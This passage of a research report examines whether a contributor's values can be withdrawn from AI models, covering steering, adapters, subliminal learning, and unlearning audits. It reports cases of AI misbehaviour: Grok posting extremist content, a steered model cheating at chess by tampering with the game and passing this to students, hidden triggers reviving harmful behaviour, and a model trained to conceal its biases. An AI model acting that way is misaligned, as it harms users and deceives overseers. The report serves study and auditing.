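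Vectors for two values are less likely to be perpendicular than vectors for language and brevity. Jin and colleagues found that vectors for related values, such as those in the same Schwartz group, tended to be similar. Some vectors for values that the theory treats as opposites, including security and self-direction, were also similar. *VIAS* (2026), which studies steering towards several organisational values at once, also notes that steering one value can shift related ones. *Steering Geometry* (2026) reports that methods whose vectors better match Schwartz's structure strengthen compatible values and weaken opposing ones. Withdrawing a vector for tradition could therefore also make the model less inclined towards conformity, even if another contributor had asked for conformity and never withdrew that request.

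Some newer methods adjust the strengths automatically, which can make withdrawal harder. Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, train gates for all the vectors together, so that each gate adjusts for the other interventions. This works better than fixed strengths, but Ben's gate was trained to work alongside Ana's vector, so the deployer has to retrain the gates if she withdraws it. ORBIT needs no training. It calculates a single rotation of the activations from all the contributors' vectors, so the deployer can recalculate it without Ana's.

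### Persona vectors and steering during training

Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (2025) applied the contrasting-examples method to character traits such as flattery, malice and a tendency to invent facts. An automated system needs only a trait's name and description. It writes instructions that encourage or discourage the trait, collects the model's answers under both, and computes the average difference in activations.

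Such vectors work better for some traits than for others. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) tested 53 traits and found that steering mostly amplified exaggerated or undesirable styles. In one model, it raised the score for hyperbole by 42 points on average and the score for impoliteness by 41, but lowered the score for respectfulness by nearly 2. The model was respectful by default. If a contributor supplies a vector for a value the model already has, adding or withdrawing it may therefore make little difference.

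Anthropic's researchers also used persona vectors during fine-tuning. To stop a model from picking up a bad trait from its training data, they steered it towards that trait while it trained. Because the vector already supplied the trait, training built less of it into the weights. Once they removed the vector, the model showed less of the trait than one trained without steering, and it kept its general abilities better than a model steered away from the trait after training.

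In the single-weight model, suppose the output is the weight plus the amount the steering vector adds. Training closes half the gap between the output and its target by changing only the weight. The data trains the model toward flattery, with a target output of 10.

| | Output before training | Change in the weight | Output after training, without the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0 | +5 | 5 |
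| A push of 6 towards flattery | 6 | +2 | 2 |

Removing the vector leaves a lasting difference of 3 in the weight, as the last column shows. That difference was intended here, but the same thing can happen by accident, as it can with adapters, if a deployer fine-tunes a model on Ben's candid conversations while Ana's candour vector is attached. If Ana then withdraws, the model ends up *less* candid than if her vector had never been attached, and the deployer has to repeat the fine-tuning without it.

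A contributor whose vector is used only during training is the least able to withdraw her contribution. By the time the model is in use, the deployer has already removed the vector, and all its effects are in the shared weights.

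## Effects that survive in other modules, other models and saved text

A component's effects may remain after a deployer has completely removed it. Other modules that were trained while it was attached may still behave differently because of it. The model may also have written answers under its influence that people kept, published or used to train other models.

### Modules trained while it was attached

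Anthropic's researchers used steering vectors during training to keep a trait out of the weights, and an adapter can do the same. In *Inoculation Adapters*, a study from the Center on Long-Term Risk, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) worked with training data that teaches a wanted and an unwanted trait together. They first trained an adapter on examples of the unwanted trait alone. They then froze it, attached it to the model and trained a second adapter on the mixed data. After training, they discarded the first adapter and kept the second.

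One of the nine experiments used 5,000 pieces of reckless advice about extreme sports, translated into French. Training on such data tends to make a model harmful in general, and the researchers wanted the model to learn to answer in French without this effect. They first trained one adapter on about 5,000 harmful answers to unrelated questions, then kept it attached while they trained a second adapter on the French data. Because the first adapter already made the model harmful, training added less harmfulness to the second. After the researchers discarded the first adapter, the model still answered in French and was less harmful than a model trained on the French data in the ordinary way.

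Another experiment shows even more clearly how one adapter can depend on another. The training data were French answers in a cipher that moves the first letter of each word 7 places along the alphabet, the second letter 8 places and so on, so that "oui" becomes "vcr". A Llama model with 70 billion weights slowly began to learn the cipher from 50,000 of these answers. When the researchers attached an adapter that had already learned the cipher and then trained a second adapter, the second learned only the remaining part of the task. It learned French but did not reliably learn the cipher, although its training data contained no ordinary French.

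Riché and colleagues compared their method with four others. Inoculation prompting means asking the model to show the unwanted trait during training. Preventative steering is the method Anthropic's researchers used. Concept ablation fine-tuning blocks the directions in the activations that represent the trait. The fourth method penalises the model for drifting from its original answers on neutral questions. Averaged over the nine experiments, their adapters offered the best trade-offs between suppressing the unwanted trait and keeping the wanted one. The simplest version suppressed the unwanted trait strongly but kept less of the wanted trait than prompting or steering. The uncertainty was large, so the size of the adapters' advantage is unclear.

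A contributor should care more about the comparison with an adapter trained on the same data with nothing attached. Suppose Ana's adapter was attached while Ben's was training, and she later withdraws it. Retraining Ben's adapter without hers would produce that comparison adapter, so the suppression that Riché and colleagues wanted would be a residual effect of Ana's contribution.

One adapter can affect what a second one learns even when they concern different subjects. When the researchers attached an adapter of random numbers with the same overall size, the second adapter learned much the same as it did with nothing attached. But an adapter for an unrelated trait, such as writing in capital letters, changed the result in several experiments and tended to weaken both traits. A deployer therefore can't assume that Ben's adapter is unaffected just because Ana's was about something else.

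Text in the prompt during training can also leave effects. In some of the comparison runs, the researchers trained a model with an instruction to be malicious and then removed it. The model seemed safe under ordinary prompts, but some harmful behaviour returned under prompts that resembled the old instruction, including prompts telling the model *not* to be malicious. The researchers found no such triggers with the simplest inoculation adapter in the three experiments where they looked for them.

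If Ana withdraws, the deployer therefore has to retrain every module that trained while her adapter or her text was active.

### Models trained on its answers

Developers often train one model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported that a student can pick up a teacher's trait from text unrelated to that trait, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Nature* published their work in 2026.

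*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual experiment. Researchers give the teacher a system prompt such as "You love owls" and ask it to continue short lists of numbers. They keep only the answers that consist entirely of numbers in the right format. They then fine-tune a student on these lists, starting from the same base model but without the system prompt, and ask it in 50 ways to name its favourite animal. In the paper's own version, with 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student trained through a rank-1 adapter named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained on the same lists.

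A student model can acquire a value from its teacher by training only on the teacher's answers about numbers. Suppose that each model has two weights, *p* and *q*, which both start at 0. Its output for numbers is *p* + *q*, and its candour depends on *p* alone. Ana's contribution raises the teacher's *p* to 2, which also raises the teacher's output for numbers to 2. A student that starts from (0, 0) is then trained to match that output. The gradient is the same for both weights, so they rise together and stop at (1, 1), which gives the student half of the teacher's candour. If Ana then withdraws, the deployer can return the teacher's *p* to 0, but the student's *p* stays at 1.

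The result depends on the student's starting weights. A student that starts from (0, 3) already produces 3 for numbers, so matching the teacher's 2 lowers both weights by 0.5 and makes the student slightly less candid.

### Does the student need the same starting point?

Cloud and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, training a student model on a teacher model's outputs moves the student towards the teacher if both started from the same weights. When they tried to pass a preference for owls from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, it did not transfer. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also reports that preferences for cats, dogs or tigers did not transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction.

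Later work found exceptions. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran thousands of trials on small open models with known training histories. They measured how often a student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did, and by how much these students exceeded their own controls.

| Teacher and student | Share of students above every control | Median gain among those students |
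|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Even in the fourth row, 5,010 students beat every control, whereas chance would rarely have produced more than 586. The effect can therefore occur without a shared start, though a shared start makes it much larger. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's language.

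Tang and colleagues also had the student write ordinary text and learn from the probabilities that the teacher gave to every possible next token. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Much of the signal came from the probabilities of the animal names. When a smaller Pythia model taught a larger one, leaving those names out of the training removed almost all of the effect.

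Traits may pass between different models more easily through ordinary prose than through lists of numbers. Feng and colleagues describe experiments by other researchers in which a teacher model with a fondness for the United Kingdom, Catholicism or Ronald Reagan answered everyday questions. Filters removed every answer that mentioned the favourite, and a judge model that was told what to look for removed subtler signs. Student models trained on the remaining answers still picked up the preference, even when the teacher had a different base model. Later investigation found faint traces of the preference in the wording, which people and models could often spot. A deployer's training data looks more like these answers than like lists of numbers, so using a different base model offers little protection.

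A teacher model can also pass on a preference by selecting training data it didn't write. In another method that Feng and colleagues tested, a model with a prompt about loving owls only selects pairs from an existing set of preference judgements, and a student trained on those pairs can come to like owls too. Ana's principle could likewise influence a student if a deployer uses a model with the principle in its prompt to choose the student's training examples, and then deletes the principle.

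### From owls to skills and rules

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued that the effect was fragile because it was strongest at intermediate adapter ranks and disappeared when all the student's weights were trained. Feng and colleagues showed that this pattern came from using one learning rate for every rank. When they tuned the rate for each rank, transfer was strongest at the lowest ranks, and full fine-tuning on 500,000 lists also worked. Whether a student picks up a strong preference or almost none from the same data can therefore depend on how it is trained.

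The other finding of Nief and colleagues still shows how easily a deployer could miss the effect. One of their students chose the wolf 50.4% of the time with the system prompt used in training, but only 12.9% with no system prompt. The untrained model's rate was 8.9%.

A liking for owls is simpler than most values, so Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested more complicated traits in *Beyond Owls*, always with the same base model for teacher and student. They trained one teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on that teacher's lists of numbers answered in French for 23.5% of such prompts and for none that contained a man's name. Many values have this conditional form, such as a rule to decline medical questions but answer others.

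A steering vector made another teacher cheat at chess, in a setting where a model could win only by tampering with the game. Students trained on numbers from this teacher tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model and at most 7.3% for students of teachers without the cheating vector. Setting the teacher's steering strength to zero afterwards would not have changed the students.

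A deployer that discovers such a student has no easy way to correct it. For unlearning, the forget set would be number lists that look like any others. Subtracting one steering vector would probably leave some of a skill learned this way behind, though it might work if the student had simply absorbed the teacher's vector, as *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* proposes. When Dubiński and colleagues taught students a skill through subliminal learning, the best single vector they could find reproduced only part of it. In a letter-counting task, the vector raised accuracy from 27.3% to 48.8%, while subliminal learning raised it to 59.8%. The reliable remedy is to regenerate the training data with a teacher that lacks the contribution and retrain the student on the new data.

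### The goblins in OpenAI's logs

A company's own stored answers can carry a trait from one model to the next. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example. ChatGPT used to offer a "Nerdy" personality, which combined a system prompt with a reward during training for playful language. The reward unintentionally favoured answers that mentioned goblins and gremlins in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. As these mentions became more common during training, they increased at nearly the same relative rate in answers written without the Nerdy prompt.

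OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned the creatures less often. GPT-5.5 never had the personality, yet it mentioned them more often than GPT-5.4 did. When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning examples, it found many mentions of goblins. OpenAI describes a loop in which it rewarded a model for playful answers, some of which mentioned goblins, and then used the answers as training examples. GPT-5.5 had also begun training before OpenAI found the faulty reward, so the stored answers may not fully explain its behavior.

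OpenAI removed the reward and filtered out training data containing creature words. It also gave Codex, its coding agent, an instruction against mentioning goblins. The filter was possible because the habit showed up in particular words that could be searched for. An answer that reflects Ana's principle about candour may contain no distinctive word, so a filter of this kind could miss it.

### Grok and its own past

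On 7 July 2025, xAI changed the code behind Grok, the chatbot that replies to users on the social network X. According to the company's statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the change restored instructions that xAI had stopped using. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reports that one of them told Grok to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI found that the instruction had made Grok follow earlier posts in a conversation, including extremist ones, instead of answering responsibly or refusing.

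The earlier removal had already failed, because the retired instructions were still in the code and one update revived them. The update ran for 16 hours, until the afternoon of 8 July, when xAI disabled the chatbot. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that the company promised to remove the posts and had scheduled a new version of Grok for the following day. xAI apologised on 12 July and said it had deleted the old instructions.

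Tech Edition's *Grok chatbot now barred from referencing Elon Musk or calling itself Hitler* reports that on 13 July a user showed that Grok 4 Heavy, the most expensive version of the new model, gave its surname as "Hitler". Two days later xAI explained, in a statement quoted by the programmer Willison (2025), that Grok 4 has no surname, so it searched the internet for one and found a viral meme about the time it had called itself MechaHitler.

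According to xAI, five days after the company switched off the faulty instructions, a new model found material about an older model's behaviour through a web search. The statement doesn't make clear whether the search returned Grok's original posts, other people's jokes or news reports. This hardly matters to a deployer, because other people had already copied and discussed the posts, so deleting the originals could not have removed the story from the web.

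xAI responded by changing the prompt again. The new text tells Grok not to trust outside sources about its identity and to avoid searching for them, and xAI later added "even when asked". Another line says that its responses must not come from "any stated beliefs of past Grok". These instructions suppress the effect but leave its source in place. They also work only because questions about Grok's identity are easy to recognise. A deployer could hardly tell a model to ignore the web on every subject where an earlier version had been candid.

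Public answers can also influence later models that are trained on them. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* gives xAI a score of 0 for disclosing which usage data it trains on, so outsiders can't tell whether Grok's answers from that July were used in this way.

### Copies in other people's hands

A deployer that has published a model's weights can replace them on its own website, but not on the computers of people who have already downloaded them. Those people can keep running the old version, fine-tune it, merge it with other models or train new ones on its outputs. A licence that ends on withdrawal might give the deployer a legal claim against recipients it can identify, but it would not delete their copies.

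Published training data spreads in the same way. Feng and colleagues trained some of their student models on 10,000 number lists that another research team had released, generated by a teacher model that had a preference for cats. Feng and colleagues knew where the lists came from, but someone who downloaded them without knowing their source would see only numbers.

A contributor who wants to be able to withdraw therefore has a strong reason to ask the deployer not to release any weights trained on her contribution. If the contribution is in a separate adapter, the deployer can release the base model and keep the adapter private. That helps only if the base model has never been trained on answers generated with the adapter attached.

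### What a deployer would have to record

To trace these effects, a deployer needs records from the day the contribution arrives.

| Where the effect may be | What to record | What the deployer can do after a withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Other modules | Every adapter, vector and prompt that was active in each training run | Retrain the affected modules without the contribution |
| Its own later models | Which model wrote, ranked or selected each training example, and what was active at the time | Generate those examples again and retrain the models |
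| Logs, open conversations and agents' notes | What was active when the model wrote each answer | Delete the answers or keep them out of training |
| Public text | Where the deployer published answers | Delete its own copies and ask others to do the same |
| Released weights | What each release contained, and who is known to have it | Publish a replacement and ask people to switch |

With such records, a deployer can start from Ana's adapter and mark every answer the model wrote while the adapter was active, then every model trained on any of those answers, then those models' answers, and so on. This would find candid answers that a keyword search would miss.

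The marks spread very fast. Suppose Ana's adapter was active for one answer in 100, and the next model trains on 1,000 answers picked at random. The chance that none of them came from her adapter is 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. Almost every later model would therefore be marked, although her influence on most of them might be tiny. The records show where an effect could be but not how large it is. To keep retraining manageable, the deployer would have to exclude marked answers from training data before anyone asks to withdraw.

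Records can also be wrong. Tang and colleagues found that a published set of models, described as starting from different random weights, had all started from the same ones, so they had to train new models for their comparison. A deployer that relied on such a description might wrongly conclude that two of its models were too different for subliminal learning to matter much.

A deployer can delete its logs, and it can remove the effects from its own modules and later models by retraining them, if it still has the data and is willing to pay for the computing. No current method can recall text and weights that other people hold, and a deployer usually can't find the models that outsiders have trained on its public answers.

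## Checking that a withdrawn contribution is gone

A contributor who asks for a withdrawal often has only the deployer's word that it happened. How much she or an auditor can check depends on what the deployer lets them see. If she sees only outputs, she can ask the model questions and read its answers, perhaps along with the probabilities of the next tokens. An auditor who has the model from before and after the removal can compare how the two versions behave on the same texts. An auditor with the weights and training records can repeat the removal, for instance by unloading the contributor's adapter from a copy of the model and checking that the remaining weights match the saved base.

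The deployer always has both the original and the unlearned model, so it can compute evidence that outsiders can't. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, propose measuring how much less probable the withdrawn texts became under the unlearned model, and how clearly this drop separates them from texts that stayed. They scored eleven unlearning methods on this separation, forgetting, retained ability, and how well the methods kept outsiders from noticing what had been removed. No method did well on all four. They remedied this with an approach that includes further training to widen the drop directly.

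Its success also shows that such a drop is weak evidence, because a deployer can produce it on purpose. In the finished system, the original model still drafts the answers, and a filter rejects those to which the unlearned model assigns a much lower probability. The deployer could therefore show Ana a clear drop while still running weights trained on her data.

### What a score near chance means

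A membership test tries to tell whether a text was in a model's training data. It relies on models usually predicting their training texts better than new ones. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, measure this with the loss, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. They divide the fine-tuned model's loss by the base model's loss on the same text, so that a text doesn't look like training data just because it is easy to predict. If fine-tuning lowers the loss on a text from 3.0 to 2.4, the ratio is 0.8. For a text that was not in the training data, the loss might fall only from 3.0 to 2.9, a ratio of 0.97.

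The tester then compares withdrawn texts with texts that the model was never fine-tuned on. The usual summary is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen withdrawn text has a higher ratio than a randomly chosen comparison text. Suppose two withdrawn texts have ratios of 0.80 and 0.95, and two comparison texts have ratios of 0.90 and 0.97. The withdrawn text has the higher ratio in only one of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.25, and the withdrawn texts still look like training data. At an AUC of 0.5, the ratios don't separate the two groups, and many evaluations count that as a sign of forgetting.

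This reading is sound only if the model responds to the comparison texts as it would have responded to the withdrawn ones had it never been trained on them. To check this, Gulati and Wunder fine-tuned two small models on 1,000 records from a collection of either research abstracts or book passages, then repeated the training from the same base without 200 of the records. For comparison, they used texts that each collection's makers had labelled as unseen. The retrained models had never been fine-tuned on the 200 records, so a valid test should score them near 0.5. The researchers accepted anything from 0.45 to 0.55.

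| Collection | Llama, 1 billion weights | Qwen, 1.5 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Research abstracts (ArxivMIA) | 0.474 | 0.473 |
| Book passages (BookMIA) | 0.122 | 0.257 |

On the book passages, even a perfect deletion would have failed the test. That collection labels passages by whether they were probably in the base model's original training data, and the two groups come from different sets of books. Fine-tuning on 800 passages from one set probably also improved the model's predictions for the set's other 200. When Gulati and Wunder replaced the comparison texts with unused passages from the same source as the withdrawn ones, the Qwen score rose from 0.257 to 0.523.

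They tried this repair only after seeing the problem, and only with Qwen, so it doesn't show that the collection always fails. A simpler check, scoring the model before any fine-tuning, would have missed the problem because the score was about 0.46 on both collections, which looks harmless. A poorly matched comparison group can also cause the opposite error, giving a score of 0.5 to a model that still retains information from the withdrawn texts.

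### Three conditions on the same model

A badly damaged model can also score near 0.5, because it predicts everything poorly. Gulati and Wunder therefore require two further things of a model that passes the membership test. One is that the change was targeted, which they measure as

targeted change = (loss after unlearning − loss before) / (loss after retraining − loss before)

All three losses in this formula are for the withdrawn records, and the result must be at least 0.5. For the retained records, the change in loss divided by the same denominator must lie between −0.2 and 0.2. If the loss on the withdrawn records is 2.0 for the fine-tuned model and 2.6 for the retrained model, unlearning must raise it to at least 2.3 and may change the loss on the retained records by at most 0.12. Perplexity must also rise by no more than 10% on both the retained records and new ones.

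With Llama on the abstracts, the retrained model met every condition in all three runs. No tested configuration of gradient ascent, NPO or SCRUB met them all, although each method also trained on retained data. SCRUB trains a copy of the model to disagree with the original only on the forget set.

The gradient ascent results show why the conditions have to apply together. Gulati and Wunder tried a range of strengths. At four of them, the average membership score was near chance, but perplexity on the retained records had risen by a factor of between 13 and 49 million. A deployer that ran only the membership test would have reported that forgetting succeeded, even though the model could barely produce coherent text.

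Averages can also hide failures in individual models. At another strength, the averages over three runs met the limits for targeted change and perplexity, but only one of the three models met both limits, and none passed the membership test. An auditor should therefore judge the model the deployer intends to use.

An auditor who doesn't know how much routine updates change a model could mistake a routine update for a partial deletion. When the researchers trained a model on 200 new records and removed nothing, the targeted change on the abstracts was 0.13. Repeating the original training with different random choices produced a change of only 0.001.

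These results cover two small models fine-tuned with LoRA, and other settings of the same methods might pass. Even if a method passed, a stronger test might still find something. The retraining takes a lot of compute, but a deployer needs it only to validate the test, and can then use the test on many removals of the same type that take less compute.

Giving an auditor both models creates a privacy risk, because comparing them can reveal who withdrew. After exact retraining, the two best detectors ranked a deleted record above a retained one in more than 99% of pairs. They would still make many mistakes when deletions are rare, but they would be accurate enough to worry a contributor who wanted to withdraw privately. Gulati and Wunder project that if one record had been deleted for every 100 retained, between 37% and 79% of the flagged records would be deleted ones.

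### Values have no record to look for

A membership test could show whether the model still shows traces of Ana's example conversations, but not whether her value is gone, since a value extends to situations that the conversations never covered. Testing for the value also requires a reference, as a membership test does, so testers should compare the model's behaviour with that of a model trained without her contribution.

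Suppose they write questions on which candour matters, without copying Ana's examples, and count candid answers.

| Model | Candid answers |
|---|---|
| Base model | 30% |
| Model with everyone's contributions | 70% |
| Model retrained without Ana's contribution | 55% |

After a good removal, the model should still give candid answers about 55% of the time, because the base model was already candid in some cases and other contributors also asked for candour. If the rate drops to 30%, the deployer has removed the other contributors' contributions too, although Konduru's recoverability factor would score that result well because it measures distance from the base model. A rate of zero would suggest that the deployer has trained the model to avoid candour.

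A matching rate is necessary but not sufficient to show that a contribution is gone. Two models can both be candid 55% of the time, one mainly about money and the other mainly about health. Testers should therefore also compare the rates by subject and on questions where candour conflicts with another value, such as kindness.

If the contribution was a principle in a prompt, a separate adapter or a steering vector, and met the conditions for exact removal, the deployer can easily get the reference model by running the model without it. If it was trained into shared weights, the deployer has to retrain without it, preferably several times, because retrained models differ from one another by chance. If five retrained models give candid answers between 52% and 58% of the time, a rate of 55% after removal gives no sign that any of the contribution remains, but a rate of 64% does.

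The check also needs enough prompts. If two models each give candid answers about 55% of the time, estimating the difference between those rates to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 760 independent prompts per model, and estimating it to within 2 points takes about 4,750. No number of prompts can show that the difference is exactly zero, so Ana and the deployer should agree in advance how large a difference would count as a failure.

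The calculation is simpler for behaviour that the reference model would almost never show. Suppose the medical association's refusals all contained an unusual sentence that appeared nowhere else in the training data. After the removal, testers ask 3,000 independent medical questions and never see the sentence. If the model wrote it in a proportion *p* of its answers, the chance of this result would be

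(1 − *p*)^3,000

If the withdrawn contribution affects the model's responses at a rate *p*, the chance of seeing no effect in 3,000 independent test prompts is (1 − *p*)^3,000. This equals 5% when *p* is 1 − 0.05^(1/3,000), or about 0.001. Testers who see no effect can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. Dividing 3 by the number of prompts gives roughly the same limit.

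A rate just under 0.1% may still be too high. A model that answers a million such questions a day could write the sentence almost 1,000 times. The testers would have to ask 30,000 questions without seeing the sentence to bring the limit down to 0.01%.

The limit also applies only to questions like those in the sample. Three thousand rewordings of ten questions are much closer to ten independent questions than to 3,000. A sample of ordinary questions may also miss the prompts that matter, such as those that brought back harmful behaviour in Riché and colleagues' comparison runs. Testers who know what the contribution looked like should also sample such prompts and calculate a separate limit for them.

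### Tests that supply the answer

Some researchers test unlearning more aggressively, by training the model a little more or adding specially chosen text to the prompt, and checking whether the forgotten material returns. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, found that such tests can themselves introduce the material they appear to recover.

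In one experiment, researchers used a model released before the fictional authors in the TOFU benchmark existed, so it could not have learned about them. They fine-tuned it on multiple-choice questions about some of these authors and tested it on questions about others. Its accuracy improved on those too, although the authors were supposed to have nothing in common. A tester who saw the same improvement in an unlearned model might wrongly conclude that old knowledge had come back.

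Text in a prompt can have a similar effect. The researchers estimated that an added text of the length used in an earlier study could carry about 1,500 bits, while the correct answers it drew out amounted to about 1,430 bits. It's therefore unclear whether the answers came from what the model had kept or from the text itself.

Question format also affected the verdict. With such text added, one unlearned model scored 53.9% on questions about hazardous biology when it chose a letter, but 26.3% when it wrote the answer. The researchers recommend that testers add as little information as possible, state how much they add, and test the model in the formats people will use.

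Both recommendations matter for values. Most models will be honest about someone's business plan if asked to be, so asking Ana's model for honesty is a poor test of whether her contribution is still there. The tester should describe the plan without asking for honesty. The tester should also have the model write freely, because Raj's steering vectors for refusal worked on multiple-choice questions but not in written answers.

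A tester who retrains the unlearned model to see whether candour returns should give the reference model the same training and check whether candour returns faster or more strongly in the unlearned model.

### Comparing the insides of two models

A provider that controls a model's outputs can pass output-based checks without removing anything, as Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) showed in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*. They therefore propose checking what happens inside the model.

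The auditor runs the original and the unlearned model on the withdrawn examples and on an equal number of retained ones, and records the activations. Four measures then describe how each example's activations changed:

- which units in the network are most active
- the direction of the activation vector as a whole
- which other examples have the most similar activations
- how well the example still fits among examples with compatible labels

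Almost any further training changes activations, so the auditor subtracts the average change in the retained examples from the average change in the withdrawn ones. To find out how large a gap could arise by chance, the auditor shuffles the labels "withdrawn" and "retained" many times and recalculates the gap each time. The model passes if the second-largest of the four gaps is bigger than chance would usually produce. The auditor uses the second-largest so that one odd measurement can't decide the outcome.

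The check recognised 98.9% of genuine removals when the provider had removed a whole class, such as all the photographs of one person, and 94.9% when it had removed a tenth of the individual images. It rejected more than 99% of attempts to pass without removing anything. When the check did not compare withdrawn examples with retained ones, its accuracy in one set of tests fell from 99.1% to 84.2% for classes and from 95.7% to 77.4% for individual images.

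All of these models were image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed set of categories. Zhou and colleagues leave generative models to future work. A language model produces long texts and may express the same value in many ways, so the accuracy figures could be quite different.

Passing the check also doesn't show that a removal is complete. When the provider removed only three quarters of the requested images, the check still accepted 84% of class removals and 65% of individual-image removals. Zhou and colleagues also treated accepting approximate methods as correct, including SCRUB, which failed Gulati and Wunder's joint conditions on a language model. A pass is therefore evidence that the provider ran some unlearning procedure on the right examples, but the model may still differ from a retrained one.

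When a contribution teaches a value, the auditor could compare Ana's conversations with similar ones from contributors who stayed. But if Ben's conversations teach the same candour, removing Ana's may affect both sets about equally, in which case the auditor would find no gap even after a perfect removal.

### Traces of fine-tuning in unrelated text

The checks so far require the withdrawn examples or a good idea of what to ask. Another approach is to look for traces of a contribution in the model's activations on unrelated text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared the activations of a base model and its fine-tuned version on 10,000 ordinary web texts. The researchers averaged the difference over the first few tokens and translated it into the words it most resembled. For a model fine-tuned on false facts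 about baking cakes, these included "culinary". When the researchers added the difference to the model's activations, the model wrote text that resembled its fine-tuning data.

They gave this information to an AI agent that could also ask both models five questions, and told it to work out what the fine-tuning had taught. It identified the general aim for 91% of 33 test models. An agent with no access to the activations did so for only 39%, with 50 questions. One test model had learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers, and the agent identified this without asking any questions. This method could help a deployer find the subliminal effects described in the previous section.

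An auditor can conclude less from finding no trace than from finding one. The traces seem to come from training examples that all share a theme, so they fade when the developer adds other data. When an equal amount of unrelated text was mixed in, the agent could no longer reliably identify the aim. Fine-tuning on varied conversations left little or no detectable trace. A deployer usually trains on Ana's examples together with many others, so the test may never have been able to detect her contribution. The auditor should also run the test before the removal, and draw a conclusion from a missing trace only if the earlier test found one.

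*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that works better on mixed data. It uses only the two models' scores for every possible next token. It lists the tokens whose scores fine-tuning raised most at each point in ordinary web text, then counts how often each token appears in these lists. This found more relevant words than the activation method at every mixture tested, up to two parts unrelated text to one part fine-tuning data.

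They also tried it on a model with 70 billion weights that other researchers had trained to have 52 hidden biases and then to conceal them. The most frequently raised tokens pointed to about a third of the biases. One of these tokens was "chocolate", which matched a bias towards adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. A bias about colour words in Spanish answers appeared only when the researchers used Spanish or multilingual web text. A value such as candour might be harder to detect than the chocolate bias because it isn't tied to particular words.

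Research on these comparisons is moving quickly, and their relative strengths are unclear. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that describing activation differences in sentences revealed the secret word for most test models trained to hide one. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that nobody had compared weight-based methods with activation-based ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that it is hard to tell whether a feature of a fine-tuned model came from the fine-tuning.

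Attribution is even harder with several contributors, because any of them could have caused a given difference from the base model. The auditor should compare the model after the removal with the retraining reference, where one exists. If the model is even slightly more candid than the reference, the auditor has reason to suspect that some of Ana's contribution remains.

### Proving the procedure instead of inspecting the model

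Even someone who can read every weight may be unable to tell whether a contribution was removed, because different training data can lead to the same weights. In the single-weight example, training on Ben alone moves the weight from 0 to 2. Training on Ana and then on Dan, who wants −1, moves it from 0 to 5 and then down to 2, so nobody can tell from a final weight of 2 whether Ana took part.

*Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, 2022) describes a way for the deployer to prove how it trained a model and unlearned records. The deployer publishes hashes of the model, the list of training records and the list of deleted records. A hash is a short fingerprint of data, and in practice nobody can find two different files with the same one. Each time the deployer trains or unlearns, it also publishes a cryptographic proof that it ran the agreed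 procedure on the records behind those hashes and obtained that model. Contributors can check the proof without receiving the data or the weights.

When Ana withdraws a record, she gets another proof that it is on the list of deleted records. Every later training proof must show that no record on that list has returned to the training data. She or an auditor therefore has to keep checking these proofs for as long as the deployer updates the model.

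The proof shows only that the agreed procedure was carried out. If that procedure was retraining without Ana's record, she has strong evidence of exact deletion. If it was gradient ascent, her record may still have some effect on the model.

The deployer could also add the same text again under a new identifier. Eisenhofer and colleagues do not address this problem, because someone might really have contributed the same text. This would happen often with values, since many people would write, for example, that a model should be honest.

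The proofs take a great deal of computing. The largest model in the experiments had one hidden layer of four neurons, with about 50 weights in total, and was trained on 100 examples of ten numbers each. The proof of its training took 24 minutes to generate and almost 7 to check. Retraining gives a stronger guarantee than approximate unlearning but took longer to prove. For a simpler linear model, proving that the deployer had retrained without ten records took about 5 minutes, compared with 53 seconds for an unlearning procedure similar to gradient ascent.

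*zkUnlearner* (2025) later extended the idea with a framework that can prove removals of different sizes and resists forged proofs, and *ZK-APEX* (2025) extended it to approximate unlearning in personalised models. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) say in *zkLLMPoT* that proving the full training of a large language model remains impractical. They cite a system that needed about 15 minutes to prove each training step of an image network. At that speed, proving one of Gulati and Wunder's 186-step fine-tuning runs would take almost two days.

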